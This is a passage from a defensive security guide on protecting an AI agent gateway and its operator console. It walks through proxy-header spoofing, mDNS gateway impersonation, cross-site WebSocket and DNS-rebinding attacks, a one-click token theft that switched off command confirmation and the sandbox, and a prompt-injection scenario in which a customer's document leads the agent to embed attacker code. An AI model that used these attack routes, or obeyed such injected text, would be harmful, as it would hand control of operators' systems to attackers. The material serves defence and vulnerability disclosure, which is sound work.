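4. It accepted the connection without a credential.
5. It approved the pairing of the stranger's device without asking the operator.

The stranger could then read the configuration, which contained the passwords for model providers and messaging services in plain text.

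Step 2 was correct, since any client can write such a header. The mistake came in step 3. The header's presence was a sign that a proxy had forwarded the request, in which case 127.0.0.1 was the proxy's address and the client could have been anywhere. The January fix therefore treats a connection with forwarding headers from an unlisted proxy as remote. The October 2026 documentation is stricter:

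| Rule | Client address that the gateway uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 January 2026, proxy unlisted | 127.0.0.1 | Local, with automatic pairing and no credential if the operator had set none |
| After the January fix, proxy unlisted | None, but not local | Refusal if authentication is off; otherwise the stranger needs a credential and the operator's approval |
| October 2026, proxy unlisted | None | Refusal on every route that relies on the gateway's authentication, even with the right token |
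| October 2026, proxy listed | 203.0.113.9 | Remote, so the stranger needs a credential and the operator's approval, and wrong guesses count against this address |

In the third case, an HTTP client receives error 403 with the code `proxy_attribution_required`. This happens even when the token is correct, so the operator notices the missing setting on the first day. Under the January rule, the console would have worked and the only sign would have been a warning in the log.

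Both newer rules rely on the header. A simple relay that forwards raw connections doesn't add one, so its traffic would still look local under these rules. The token would still protect the gateway, but device pairing would not. The operator should check that whatever sits in front of the gateway sends the header.

The January fix also left the same mistake in at least one other place. OpenClaw can receive iMessages through BlueBubbles, a bridge that posts them to a webhook. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), the webhook's handler accepted any loopback connection as authenticated. When there was a proxy in front, an outsider could send the agent forged messages without the webhook's password. Version 2026.2.12 fixed this. A team that finds this error in its own code should check every other use of the source address.

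### Forwarded-address headers

`X-Forwarded-For` can hold a list of addresses. By convention, each proxy adds the address that connected to it, so the list grows from left to right. This makes the header easy to forge. A client at 203.0.113.9 can send a header that already contains 127.0.0.1. A proxy that appends would pass on `127.0.0.1, 203.0.113.9`, and a program that reads the first entry would treat the client as local. A proxy that overwrites the header would pass on only `203.0.113.9`.

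In nginx, a common proxy, one variable makes the difference:

```nginx
# Overwrites whatever the client sent
proxy_set_header X-Forwarded-For $remote_addr;

# Keeps the client's text and appends to it: unsafe here
proxy_set_header X-Forwarded-For $proxy_add_x_forwarded_for;
```

With two proxies in a row, the outer one should overwrite the header, and the inner one should accept it only from the outer proxy's address. If the inner proxy overwrote it too, every request would seem to come from the outer proxy.

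A program can guard against false entries by reading the list from the right and stopping at the first address that isn't one of its own proxies, but this is easy to get wrong. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026), all OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.22 could accept false loopback entries as the client's address even when the operator had configured the trusted proxies. This weakened later authentication and rate-limit decisions. A proxy that overwrote the list would have removed the false entries before they reached the gateway.

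The list of trusted proxies matters as much as the header. An operator whose proxy's address keeps changing might trust the whole range 10.0.0.0/8, which covers 16,777,216 private addresses. Any machine in that range could then give a false origin for its requests. If the gateway still requires a token, such a machine can only evade rate limits and falsify the log, but if the gateway lets the proxy sign people in, it can impersonate any employee.

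Loopback is also too wide a range to trust on some machines. In January, Fogel and Cohen advised adding 127.0.0.1 to the trusted list if the proxy runs on the gateway's machine. OpenClaw's October documentation allows this but warns that the gateway will then trust every process on the machine to state where a request came from. The documentation tells operators to keep the token or password unless they trust all those processes equally.

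### Letting the proxy sign people in

An identity-checking proxy can replace the gateway's own login. OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth* describes this mode, which works as follows for an employee called Eva:

1. Eva opens the console's address, and the proxy sends her to the firm's login service.
2. After she has signed in, the proxy deletes any identity header that her browser sent and writes its own, such as `x-forwarded-user: eva@forwarder.example`.
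3. The gateway checks that the connection comes from an address in `trustedProxies`.
4. It reads Eva's name from the header and compares it with the list of permitted users.
5. It accepts her without asking for a token or password.

The firm can then require a second factor at sign-in and close a departing employee's account in one place. But the gateway receives no proof that Eva signed in. It relies on the header, so the proxy must be the only sender able to supply it. OpenClaw tells operators not to use this mode if any path to the gateway bypasses the proxy.

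The address check in step 3 would reject an ordinary direct connection, but it doesn't remove that condition, because a hostile program on the proxy's machine shares the proxy's address. Some container networks also replace the source address of outside connections with one of their own, which may be on the trusted list. In either case, an intruder can pass as Eva just by putting her name in the header. A firewall that lets only the proxy reach the gateway's port blocks most of these routes.

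A signature on the header could provide the missing proof, but only if the gateway verified it. The iximiuz Labs tutorial uses the proxy Pomerium, which sends a signed token alongside Eva's email address. The tutorial describes the token as proof that the request came through Pomerium. OpenClaw can require the token's header but checks only that it is present and not blank, so an intruder who reached the gateway from a trusted address could fill it with any text.

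To prevent bypasses of the proxy, OpenClaw in this mode rejects loopback connections by default, as well as connections from the machine's other addresses. It also won't start if the operator has set a shared token, because a program on the machine could use the token to get in without the proxy. The built-in security audit always reports the mode as critical to remind operators that security now depends on the proxy. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) describes a flaw in the mode that let connections from untrusted websites skip an origin check and gain administrator access.

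An empty list of permitted users admits everyone who can sign in at the proxy, which may be the whole firm. Automatic device approval, off by default, lets anyone who takes over an employee's account add a new device without the operator's approval. Paired devices also have their own credentials, so when an employee leaves, the operator should revoke the employee's devices and close any open connections, as well as remove the employee's name from the list.

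### When Tailscale login also opened the HTTP routes

With Tailscale Serve, OpenClaw by default lets people open the console without a token. Tailscale adds the user's login name to the request as a header. The gateway looks up the owner of the forwarded address through the Tailscale software on its own machine, and accepts the header only if the two names match. This check is stronger than relying on the header alone, because a false name would not match.

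The tokenless login should have applied only to the console's WebSocket. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026), also known as CVE-2026-32045, describes how it spread.

**Cause.** The console's WebSocket and the gateway's HTTP routes used the same authentication code, which did not distinguish between them.

Versions up to 2026.2.19-2 were vulnerable if the operator had enabled tokenless Tailscale login and the caller could reach the gateway through the trusted network.

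The caller could use HTTP routes without the token or password the operator had set for them. The advisory's severity score is 6.9 out of 10 (medium).

**Fix.** In version 2026.2.21, each part of the program has to request tokenless login explicitly, and only the console's WebSocket does so.

The maintainers say the flaw did not affect their recommended setup. This is hard to accept at face value, because that setup restricts tokenless login to the console's WebSocket, and the flawed versions failed to enforce that restriction. A better reason for less concern is that the caller already needed access to the private network.

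OpenClaw now accepts these identity headers only on a separate local port reserved for Tailscale. A program on the same machine might still imitate Tailscale there, so the documentation tells operators to turn off tokenless login if they don't trust all the code on the machine. It should be off for the forwarder anyway, because a verified Tailscale login also lets a new browser skip the usual pairing step, and someone who took over an employee's Tailscale account would face no other check at the gateway.

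### Containers

Inside a container, OpenClaw's gateway listens on every interface by default, so other containers on the same network can connect to it directly, even though the standalone container image publishes no port to the outside. If the forwarder ran a document converter on that network and an attacker took over the converter through a malicious file, the attacker could reach the gateway. The converter and the gateway should be on separate container networks.

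Publishing a port forwards connections from the machine into the container. In Docker, the most common container software, a short form of the setting opens the port on every address of the machine:

```text
-p 18789:18789              every network the machine is on
-p 127.0.0.1:18789:18789    loopback only
```

On Linux, the machine's firewall may not block outsiders from a port published with the short form. Docker sends traffic for published ports through its own forwarding rules, bypassing the input rules that UFW, a common firewall tool, normally uses to block a port. As a result, UFW's status can list port 18789 as blocked even though outsiders can connect to it.

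OpenClaw advises operators to put their rules in a chain called `DOCKER-USER`, which Linux applies before Docker's own. Three details can defeat them:

- IPv6 has separate rules, so a port may be closed over IPv4 and open over IPv6.
- A rule that names a network interface, such as `eth0`, has no effect on a server that calls the interface something else.
- OpenClaw's sample rules admit all private addresses. They keep out the internet but leave the port open to the office network.

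Publishing the port on loopback avoids most of this, because the operator doesn't need a firewall rule to undo the setting. In Docker's host networking mode, the container shares the machine's addresses, so by default the gateway listens on every network the machine is on.

### False gateways on the local network

An attacker may not need to reach the gateway if they can direct the operator's software to a fake one. OpenClaw's optional discovery plugin uses mDNS, a protocol that devices use to announce their services to everyone on a local network. The plugin starts automatically on Macs and only on request elsewhere. Since mDNS has no authentication, any device on the network can announce itself as a gateway.

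Early OpenClaw apps relied too much on these announcements. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-26327* (2026), the iOS and macOS apps took the gateway's address from the announcement. The iOS and Android apps also let an announced certificate fingerprint replace the one they had saved to detect impostors. OpenClaw now requires apps to treat the announced details as hints and never let them override a saved fingerprint.

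A second flaw, CVE-2026-41342, affected the command-line program that sets up a connection to a remote gateway.

The GitHub Advisory Database entry *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to the setup program, which saved the address of a discovered gateway without asking the user to confirm it.

The attack worked only if the attacker was on the same local network and announced a false gateway, and someone ran the remote setup on that network. Versions up to 2026.3.24 were vulnerable.

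The program could later send the real gateway's credentials or the user's traffic to the attacker. The flaw's severity score in the advisory is 7.3 or 7.4 out of 10 (high), depending on the version of the scoring system.

**Fix.** Version 2026.3.28 asks the user to confirm a discovered gateway before saving it.

VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-41342* (2026) includes a 24 April 2026 assessment in which CISA recorded no exploitation. Also, the confirmation helps only if the user can tell the right gateway from a copy with the same name. The operator should read the address and fingerprint on the gateway's own machine and give them to employees directly. With only two people to connect, the forwarder can leave discovery off.

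### Where to put the freight agent's console

The forwarder should put the console on a private overlay network and make only the task routes public. A public reverse proxy would forward only requests for the Agent Card, `/a2a`, `/chat` and the carriers' webhook to the quoting process. The console would run on a separate machine that accepts no connections from the internet. It would listen on loopback, and the overlay software would forward requests to it from the two employees' laptops. The network's access rules would admit those laptops to that one port but block the quoting agent's machine, so an attacker who took over the quoting process could not connect to the console.

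The console should keep its own employee sign-in, with a second factor that doesn't depend on the overlay network's account. Otherwise, someone who took over that account could add a laptop to the network and set the margins to zero. The maintenance scripts can run on the console's machine and connect over loopback, with their own credential.

An SSH tunnel would expose slightly less, but it would normally give the two employees a login on the machine, which they don't need in order to change a margin. An identity-checking proxy would suit a larger firm, or one whose staff work from borrowed computers. For two people, it would add a public sign-in page and headers to configure correctly, and someone would have to check after every network change that nothing could bypass the proxy. Putting the interface on the office network would let printers and visitors reach it, and wouldn't help an employee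 who works from home.

The overlay also has a drawback, because the forwarder depends on another company's service. If that service fails, the employees may be unable to change margins, although the quoting agent would continue to serve partners. For emergencies, an administrator could keep an SSH login that works only from a fixed address.

If the forwarder built its service on OpenClaw, these settings would suit the employees' gateway, which stays separate from the one that serves partners:

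```json5
{
  gateway: {
    bind: "loopback",
    tailscale: { mode: "serve" },
    auth: {
      mode: "token",
      token: "(a long random secret)",
      allowTailscale: false
    }
  },
  discovery: { mdns: { mode: "off" } }
}
```

An employee would then need an admitted laptop, the token and, for each new browser, the other employee's approval.

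## Protecting the operator interface from web pages in the operator's browser

The forwarder's overlay network admits two laptops to the console, but it can't identify which program on a laptop opened a connection. An employee's browser runs code from every site the employee visits. If a hostile page makes the browser connect to the console, the connection comes from an admitted laptop. A gateway that listens only on loopback has the same problem. Other computers can't reach it, but the operator's browser on the same machine can connect to 127.0.0.1.

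### The same-origin rule and WebSockets

Browsers separate sites by origin, which consists of the scheme (`http` or `https`), the host name and the port. Each origin has its own storage. Code from one origin can't read responses from another unless the other server permits it through CORS (Cross-Origin Resource Sharing), a set of response headers. The table compares some addresses with a console at `http://127.0.0.1:18789`.

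| Address | Same origin as the console? |
|---|---|
| `http://127.0.0.1:18789/reports/june` | Yes, because the path doesn't count |
| `http://127.0.0.1:3000` | No, because the port differs |
| `http://localhost:18789` | No, because the host name differs, even if it leads to the same machine |
| `https://attacker.example` | No |

The browser's same-origin policy mainly stops a page from reading other sites' responses. A page can still send some requests to other sites, such as form submissions, and the browser may attach the other site's cookies. An HTTP route that changes a setting should therefore require a token in the `Authorization` header, which code on another site can't add without the server's permission.

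WebSockets are also an exception to the reading restriction, because browsers don't apply CORS to them, as Luz (2026) explains in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, written for the firm Oasis Security. A page can open a WebSocket to any address the browser can reach, then send and receive messages. The browser adds an `Origin` header naming the page's origin, but leaves it to the server to accept or refuse the connection.

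Some browsers have begun to restrict access to local addresses. Luz describes what happened in February 2026 when a page loaded over HTTPS tried to open an unencrypted WebSocket to loopback:

| Browser | Result |
|---|---|
| Chrome and Edge | Allowed; the new permission prompt for local addresses didn't cover WebSockets |
| Firefox | Allowed for most users; a prompt appeared only under strict tracking protection, and only where Mozilla had rolled it out |
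| Safari | Blocked, because the connection was unencrypted |

Safari's block applies only to pages loaded over HTTPS, so an attacker could avoid it by serving the page over plain HTTP. Browser makers may close these gaps, but a console's developers can't assume every operator has a recent browser.

### What the server must check

The server should compare the `Origin` header with a list of exact origins before it considers any credential:

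```text
on each WebSocket request:
  if there is an Origin header:
    require it to equal an entry on the allowed list
  check the credential, and count every failure
  check the device's signature and approval
```

The comparison has to cover the whole value. A prefix check for `https://console.forwarder.example` would also accept `https://console.forwarder.example.attacker.example`. The list shouldn't contain `null`, because browsers send that value for several kinds of isolated page, and an attacker can create one.

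Page code can't change the `Origin` header, but any other program can set it to any value. An origin check therefore stops only hostile web pages, and the server still needs a token. Command-line programs normally send no `Origin` header, so the check doesn't block them.

In OpenClaw, the setting `gateway.controlUi.allowedOrigins` holds the list. If the operator leaves it out, OpenClaw uses the gateway's configured public origin. An entry of `*` accepts every site and so switches off the protection.

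### DNS rebinding

DNS rebinding can make a browser treat a hostile page and the console as one site. Suppose an employee opens a page at `http://attacker.example:18789`. The attacker then changes the domain's DNS record to 127.0.0.1. When the page next sends a request to its own domain, the browser connects to the gateway on the employee's machine. The scheme, hostname and port have not changed, so the browser lets the page read the gateway's responses.

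The page can't read the console's token, because the browser stored it under a different host name. But the page can read anything the gateway serves without a credential, and it can try passwords.

To prevent this, the gateway should check the `Host` header, which contains the hostname the browser requested, and refuse any request where it isn't one of the gateway's own names. A server that only checks whether `Origin` and `Host` match would let the attack through, since both would contain `attacker.example`. OpenClaw has an option, whose name begins with `dangerously`, to fall back on the `Host` header when it checks origins. HTTPS also helps because the gateway has no valid certificate for the attacker's domain, so the browser will refuse the connection.

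### CVE-2026-25253: a link that gave away the token

Until late January 2026, one click on a link could give an attacker control of an OpenClaw gateway. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) reproduces the project's advisory, and one of the discoverers, a security firm, gives the details in depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). The attack went as follows:

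1. The operator had signed in to the console before, so the browser had the gateway's token in its storage.
2. The operator clicked a link to their own console, or visited a page that opened it. The link included a value called `gatewayUrl`, which held the address of the attacker's server.
3. The console saved this address as its gateway without checking it.
4. The console connected to the address as soon as the page loaded.
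5. The console put the stored token in its opening message, so the attacker's server received it.
6. The attacker signed in to the real gateway with the token.

The same-origin rule was no help, because the console's own code read the token and sent it.

If the gateway was reachable from the internet, the attacker could carry out step 6 from anywhere. For a loopback gateway, depthfirst used a second flaw: the gateway accepted WebSocket connections from any origin. The attacker's page, still open in the operator's browser, connected to the loopback port and presented the stolen token. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes the same route to local gateways. Branquinho's firm, Ethiack, had found the flaw independently.

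The token had scopes for administration and for approving commands. depthfirst used them to turn off the confirmation prompt for dangerous commands, make the agent's commands run outside their container, and run a command on the machine. The operator did nothing after the first click. The attack didn't need a flaw in the sandbox because an operator is allowed to turn the sandbox off.

The flaw affected all versions before 2026.1.29. The CVE record, as published by GCVE (2026), gives a severity of 8.8 out of 10 (high). The score would have been 9.8 if the attack had not required a click and the other ratings had stayed the same. On 3 February, CISA recorded that a proof of concept existed, but not that anyone was exploiting the flaw.

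Other accounts of the flaw are less reliable. For example, PT Security's *Openclaw · Openclaw · CVE-2026-25253* incorrectly calls it an authentication bypass that allows server-side request forgery. The attacker signed in with a valid token, and the operator's browser, not the server, made the request to the attacker's address.

Version 2026.1.29 asks the operator to confirm a new gateway address before the console connects. This relies on the operator noticing a strange address, which later changes made less necessary. According to OpenClaw's *Control UI (browser)*, by April the console kept each token with its gateway address and required an explicit credential for an address that came from a link. It also ignored addresses from links when another page had embedded the console in a frame. This prevents clickjacking, in which a hostile site hides a page under its own and tricks the visitor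 into clicking on it.

Upgrading doesn't invalidate a token that an attacker has already copied, so depthfirst advises operators to replace any token that may have leaked.

### Guessing a password from a web page

The January fix didn't stop web pages from connecting to the gateway. In February, Luz found that a page could do so and guess the gateway's password. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) attributes this to three weaknesses:

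- The gateway checked the origin for some types of client but not others. Luz explains that a page could identify itself as the command-line program, and the gateway would ignore its `Origin` header.
- The gateway didn't limit wrong passwords from loopback. From other addresses, it allowed 10 attempts a minute, and a client that exceeded this had to wait five minutes.
- The gateway approved new devices from loopback without asking the operator.

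The gateway treated a loopback connection as coming from a program the operator had chosen to run. A browser also connects from loopback, but much of the code it runs is written by strangers and loaded from web pages.

The attack worked only if the operator opened the attacker's page and the gateway was reachable on loopback, as it is by default, and used a guessable password rather than a token. A successful attacker got an operator session. Versions up to 2026.2.24 were vulnerable. Version 2026.2.25 checks the origin of other browser clients that connect directly, limits wrong guesses from browsers even on loopback, and silently pairs a browser only if it is using the console.

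Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack that let a website take over an agent if the user visited the site and had a guessable password. Oasis Security ran the whole attack from an unrelated website, and the user saw no sign of it. The company's claim that any website could do this with no user interaction overstates the finding. OSV's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5 (high), while the advisory also lists 5.7 (medium) under the newer version of the scoring system.

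Whether guessing succeeds depends mostly on the secret. At an assumed 100 guesses a second:

```text
10,000 common passwords:  10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 seconds
32 random bytes:          2^256 possibilities ≈ 1.2 × 10^77
                          1.2 × 10^77 ÷ 100 ≈ 1.2 × 10^75 seconds

≈ 3.7 × 10^67 years
```

Luz measured more than 300 guesses a second from a browser, enough to try all 10,000 passwords in about half a minute. With a limit of 10 attempts a minute, the list would take about 17 hours. The limit makes the attack much harder, since few people leave a hostile page open that long, but a common password could still be guessed.

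The command `openssl rand -hex 32` generates 32 random bytes and prints them as 64 hexadecimal characters. OpenClaw won't start with a blank secret or a placeholder from its published examples, and its security audit warns about secrets shorter than 24 characters. But a long secret can still be easy to guess, because a 30-character line from a well-known song may be on an attacker's list.

OpenClaw now counts wrong guesses from browsers on loopback separately for each origin, so a hostile page can't use up the attempts and lock the operator out of the real console. An attacker with many domains would get a separate allowance for each, so the origin check is still needed.

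### A missing origin check behind a proxy

The February fix covered browsers that connected directly to the gateway but exempted those that came through a trusted proxy, which left a flaw described in the GitHub Advisory Database as GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286. When a proxy signed people in and a request arrived with proxy headers, the gateway skipped its origin check, even if an `Origin` header showed that the request came from a browser.

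Suppose Eva has signed in at the proxy and then opens a hostile page in another tab. The page opens a WebSocket to the proxy's address. Eva's browser attaches her sign-in cookie, and the proxy adds her name. The gateway then accepts the connection as hers, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a token or guess a password.

The flaw affected gateways that used this sign-in mode and relied on the list of allowed origins to block other sites. The attacker also needed a victim whose browser could reach the proxy. In the project's test, a page from an untrusted origin obtained the admin scope and read the gateway's configuration. The advisory's severity score is 8.1 (high). All versions before 2026.3.11 were vulnerable. Version 2026.3.11 checks the origin of every WebSocket connection from a browser, with or without proxy headers.

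The proxy can add a second barrier by marking its sign-in cookie `SameSite=Strict`, which stops browsers from attaching the cookie to requests that other sites start. But browsers treat all subdomains of one domain as the same site, so a hostile page on a neglected subdomain of `forwarder.example` could still send requests that carry Eva's cookie.

### How device pairing works

OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* and its related pages describe the steps by which a browser gets its key and the operator's approval:

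1. On the first visit, the console creates a key pair in the browser. The device's identifier is a fingerprint of the public key, and the private key stays in that browser profile.
2. When the browser connects, the gateway sends a challenge, which contains a nonce (a value for one use only) and the time.
3. The browser signs the nonce together with its device identifier, the role and scopes it requests, and its token.
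4. The gateway checks the signature, the nonce and the time, as well as the shared token or password.
5. If the device is new, the gateway refuses the connection and adds a request to a list. An operator reviews the request, including its role and scopes, and approves or rejects it.
6. After approval, the gateway issues a device token limited to the approved role and scopes. The browser uses it for later connections.

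This is the part of the browser's connection message that identifies the device:

```json
"device": {
  "id": "(fingerprint of the public key)",
  "publicKey": "(the browser's public key)",
  "signature": "(signature over the challenge and the request)",
  "signedAt": 1791367200000,
  "nonce": "(the value from the challenge)"
}
```

Somebody who records this message can't use it again, because the gateway will send a different nonce next time.

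If the browser later requests wider scopes, the gateway keeps the old approval and asks for a new one. An operator can revoke one device without changing the shared secret for everyone else. If Eva loses her laptop, the forwarder can revoke that laptop's browser while her colleague keeps working. Clearing the browser's data deletes the key, so it has to pair again. The operator should then remove the old entry.

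### What pairing adds, and what it can't stop

With a shared token alone, anyone who copies the token can open the console from any computer that can reach it. With pairing, the thief also needs an approved device or an operator who approves a new one. But pairing leaves several gaps:

- It doesn't cover the gateway's HTTP endpoints, where the shared token is enough.
- It doesn't hold back a hostile program on the gateway's own machine, because of the automatic approval on loopback.
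- Malicious code in the console's own page can act through a browser that the operator has already approved.
- An operator who expects a request from a colleague may approve an attacker's request by mistake.

Automatic approval depends on the gateway judging correctly whether a connection is local. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026) describes a flaw that let a caller make its connection look local during pairing and obtain a lasting device token with admin rights. The caller already needed network access and a way through authentication, but could use the flaw to turn temporary access into access that lasted until somebody noticed the extra device. OSV's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 (high) and lists versions before 2026.5.22 as affected. The forwarder can avoid depending on the gateway's judgement by regularly reviewing the list of paired devices, which takes little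 time with two employees.

Exceptions for browsers without a device key have also caused problems. OSV's *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99* (2026) reports that when a proxy handled sign-in, sessions from these browsers could keep privileged scopes they had merely claimed. Version 2026.3.22 fixed this.

### An option that bypassed pairing over plain HTTP

Browsers withhold some cryptographic functions from pages loaded over unencrypted HTTP, except on the local machine. Early versions of the console needed these functions to create a device key. An operator who opened the console over plain HTTP from another computer couldn't pair, so OpenClaw offered the `allowInsecureAuth` option.

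According to GCVE's *GHSA-3CVX-236H-M9FJ* (2026), when an operator switched the setting on and made the gateway available over plain HTTP, the console accepted a valid credential without the usual device identity and pairing. An attacker who had intercepted the credential, or found it elsewhere, could get privileged access. The flaw, also known as CVE-2026-32034, affected versions up to 2026.2.19-2 and was fixed in 2026.2.21.

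The advisory rates the vulnerability moderate because the operator had to choose an insecure setup. But plain HTTP exposes the token, so the option removed the pairing check when the token check was weakest. The fix limited the option to sessions on the local machine and stopped it from bypassing pairing.

OpenClaw no longer needs the option because the console now creates its key with its own code, which lets OpenClaw require pairing over plain HTTP too. An eavesdropper can't copy the private key because the browser never sends it. But an attacker who can alter the traffic can change the console's page and capture whatever the operator types or does there. Employees should therefore use HTTPS for any console that isn't on their own machine.

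### Pages that the agent writes

An agent may produce web pages, such as a chart or an interactive report. Suppose hidden instructions in a customer's document lead the freight agent to include an attacker's code in a quotation page. If the forwarder serves this page from the console's address, the browser gives it the console's origin. When an employee opens the page, the code can read the console's stored token and connect to the gateway. The origin check allows the connection because the page's origin is on the allowed list.

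OpenClaw's documentation warns operators not to let agent-written pages share an origin with privileged interfaces. The gateway serves these pages under a different path from the console, but that doesn't give them a different origin.

When the console displays such a page inside a conversation, it uses a sandboxed frame with three settings. The strict setting blocks all scripts. The default allows scripts but gives the page a separate origin. The `trusted` setting allows scripts and lets the page keep its real origin, which is the console's origin if the page comes from the gateway's address. Operators should avoid this setting for anything the agent has written. An employee who opens the same page in its own tab loses the frame's protection.

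GitLab lists an OpenClaw flaw in which the console inserted the assistant's name and avatar into a script on its page without sanitizing them, so a crafted name could run code in the console's origin.

Serving agent-written pages from a different port would give them a separate origin, but browsers share cookies between ports on the same host. A separate domain is safer, particularly if the console's sign-in uses cookies. The forwarder could serve quotation pages from `forwarder-pages.example`, with no sign-in cookies and no route from that server to the console.

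### A checklist for the console

The forwarder's team can take these steps in order:

1. Run a current release. For OpenClaw, version 2026.5.22 or later includes every fix that has a version number in this section.
2. Replace any password that a person made up with 32 random bytes.
3. Serve the console over HTTPS, unless the browser and the gateway are on the same machine.
4. List the console's exact origins and refuse all others, whatever type of client the caller claims to be and whether or not a proxy forwarded the request.
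5. Refuse requests whose `Host` header contains an unknown name.
6. Limit wrong guesses from browsers, including those on loopback.
7. Require pairing for every browser. Before approving a request, confirm with the colleague that they have just made it.
8. Make sure that a link can't change the address to which the console sends its token.
9. Move agent-written pages to a separate domain and keep them in a sandboxed frame when the console displays them.
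10. Open the console in a browser profile that the employee uses for nothing else. A malicious link clicked during ordinary browsing then opens a console with no stored token. A page in the ordinary profile can still connect to loopback, so this step doesn't replace the origin check.

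## Testing for exposure and responding to it

The forwarder's design keeps the console on a private network, but one careless container setting can expose it without anyone noticing. The team therefore has to test what someone outside the network can reach. Several companies scan the whole internet for exposed agents, but readers often overinterpret their counts.

### How scanners count agents

A scanner connects to ports on huge numbers of addresses, sends an ordinary request and compares the response with known patterns. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* identified installations by the title of the console's web page. The search included "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control" but not "OpenClaw Control". The project had just taken the name OpenClaw, so the search probably missed the newest installations.

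In *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), the security firm Hunt.io searched for instances by matching page titles, hashes of the response headers and the page, certificate details, and the names of the console's script files. Those names change with each release, so they can also reveal the version. Only 47% of the instances it found used OpenClaw's default port. Most of the others used 80 or 443, the ordinary web ports, so moving a console to another port doesn't hide it.

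SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports finding more than 40,000 exposed OpenClaw instances in the first 24 hours of scanning, and TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* gives the exact figure. According to a community project's review, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, SecurityScorecard found the instances by matching the console's icon, certificate names and domain records. ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, an unofficial guide, dates the count to 2 February, but SecurityScorecard published it on 9 February.

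In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz counted instances for the firm Bitsight over 13 days, while Censys counted them on a single date. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* used a stricter test for MCP servers. Its probe completed the protocol's opening exchange and requested each server's list of tools, but never ran any of them.

| Scanner | Date in 2026 | Software | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
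| Censys | 31 January | OpenClaw | 21,639 |
| Hunt.io | Published 3 February | OpenClaw | About 17,500 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | OpenClaw | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Published 9 February | OpenClaw | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses |
| Censys | 28 April | MCP | 12,520, at 8,758 addresses |
| Censys | 6 May | MCP | Over 21,000 |

Later OpenClaw counts vary far more. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) describes a tripling from figures reported the same day. New installations can't plausibly explain such a fast rise, and ClawDocs attributes it to expanded detection. For late March, *ASTELD* (2026) relays a count of about 500,000, while Censys reportedly counted 63,070 on 31 March. An eightfold gap must come mostly from differences in method, so these counts can't show how fast exposure grew or shrank.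 The rise in MCP servers has a similar problem, because Censys began looking for them only on 24 April.

### Reachable, open, vulnerable and attacked

These counts show only that a service answered a request from the internet. People often confuse this with three further claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The first is that the service is open without a login. Censys found that most of the OpenClaw consoles it could load still required a token. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, cites a count of over 900 gateways without authentication, far below the totals above. The survey also seems to attribute two other products' vulnerabilities to OpenClaw, so its figure may be unreliable.

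Of the 12,520 MCP services, 11,379 listed at least one tool for the scanner. Some of them, such as weather services, may be public on purpose. About 90 advertised tools with names like `run_command`, which no one should expose to the public. Censys didn't test whether any of these tools worked, and it suspects that one server, with apparent API keys on 18 hosts, was a decoy.

Another claim is that the service runs a vulnerable version. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of the 40,214 instances it found (32%) as open to remote code execution. Its own page gives 35.4%, perhaps from a later reading of its live data. But a stranger can't necessarily take over a flagged gateway just by connecting to it. Of the three flaws SecurityScorecard cited, one needs the operator to click a link, one is in the Mac app's handling of SSH, and one lets commands escape a container. Hunt.io labelled all of the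 17,500 instances it found as vulnerable because of their page titles. It also described the one-click flaw as an open address for exporting credentials, which contradicts the project's advisory.

An old version is still a serious warning sign. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April, about six a day. A gateway that missed two months of updates would lack many fixes, though not all of them would matter to its setup.

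There is little evidence of actual attacks on exposed gateways. SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. The company's threat intelligence chief predicted that criminals would build a botnet from exposed gateways, but did not report one. ClawDocs relays a report from Terrace Networks that scanning for exploitable gateways began within hours of public announcements, which is consistent with the probes that reached Pillar Security's decoy within minutes. MITRE (2026) includes the one-click flaw among its OpenClaw cases, but only as a researcher's demonstration.

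The best-documented real attacks came through add-ons, so closing the gateway's port would not have stopped them. ClawDocs reports that 335 add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace installed password-stealing software on Macs.

### Testing one's own deployment

The forwarder's team should test from a rented server with no special access and from an employee's laptop on the private network. The first test shows what anyone on the internet can reach. The second shows whether the console would keep out somebody who got past the network rules.

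The team should first scan the ports at every machine's address with nmap, a common scanner, because the domain name may lead only to the reverse proxy. Before each test with a bad credential, the team should send the same request with a good one. If the good credential fails too, a refusal of the bad one shows only that the route is broken.

```text
nmap -Pn -p- 198.51.100.20       all TCP ports over IPv4
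nmap -6 -Pn -p- 2001:db8::20     all TCP ports over IPv6
```

| Test, in order | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Scan all ports from outside | Only port 443 on the public proxy answers | Another open port points to a container or firewall setting. If it is open only over IPv6, the firewall rules probably cover only IPv4. |
| Request every listed route without a credential | The Agent Card and `/chat` work, `/a2a` and `/hooks/rates` return 401, and the proxy answers 404 for the rest | Data from `/a2a` means that authentication is off. A 401 from `/console` means that the proxy forwards operator requests and only the login protects them. |
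| Repeat with a wrong token | The same refusals, then a temporary block after repeated failures | Success means that the server checks only whether a token is present. Without a block, an attacker can keep guessing. |
| Repeat with an expired token | 401 | The server doesn't check the expiry time. |
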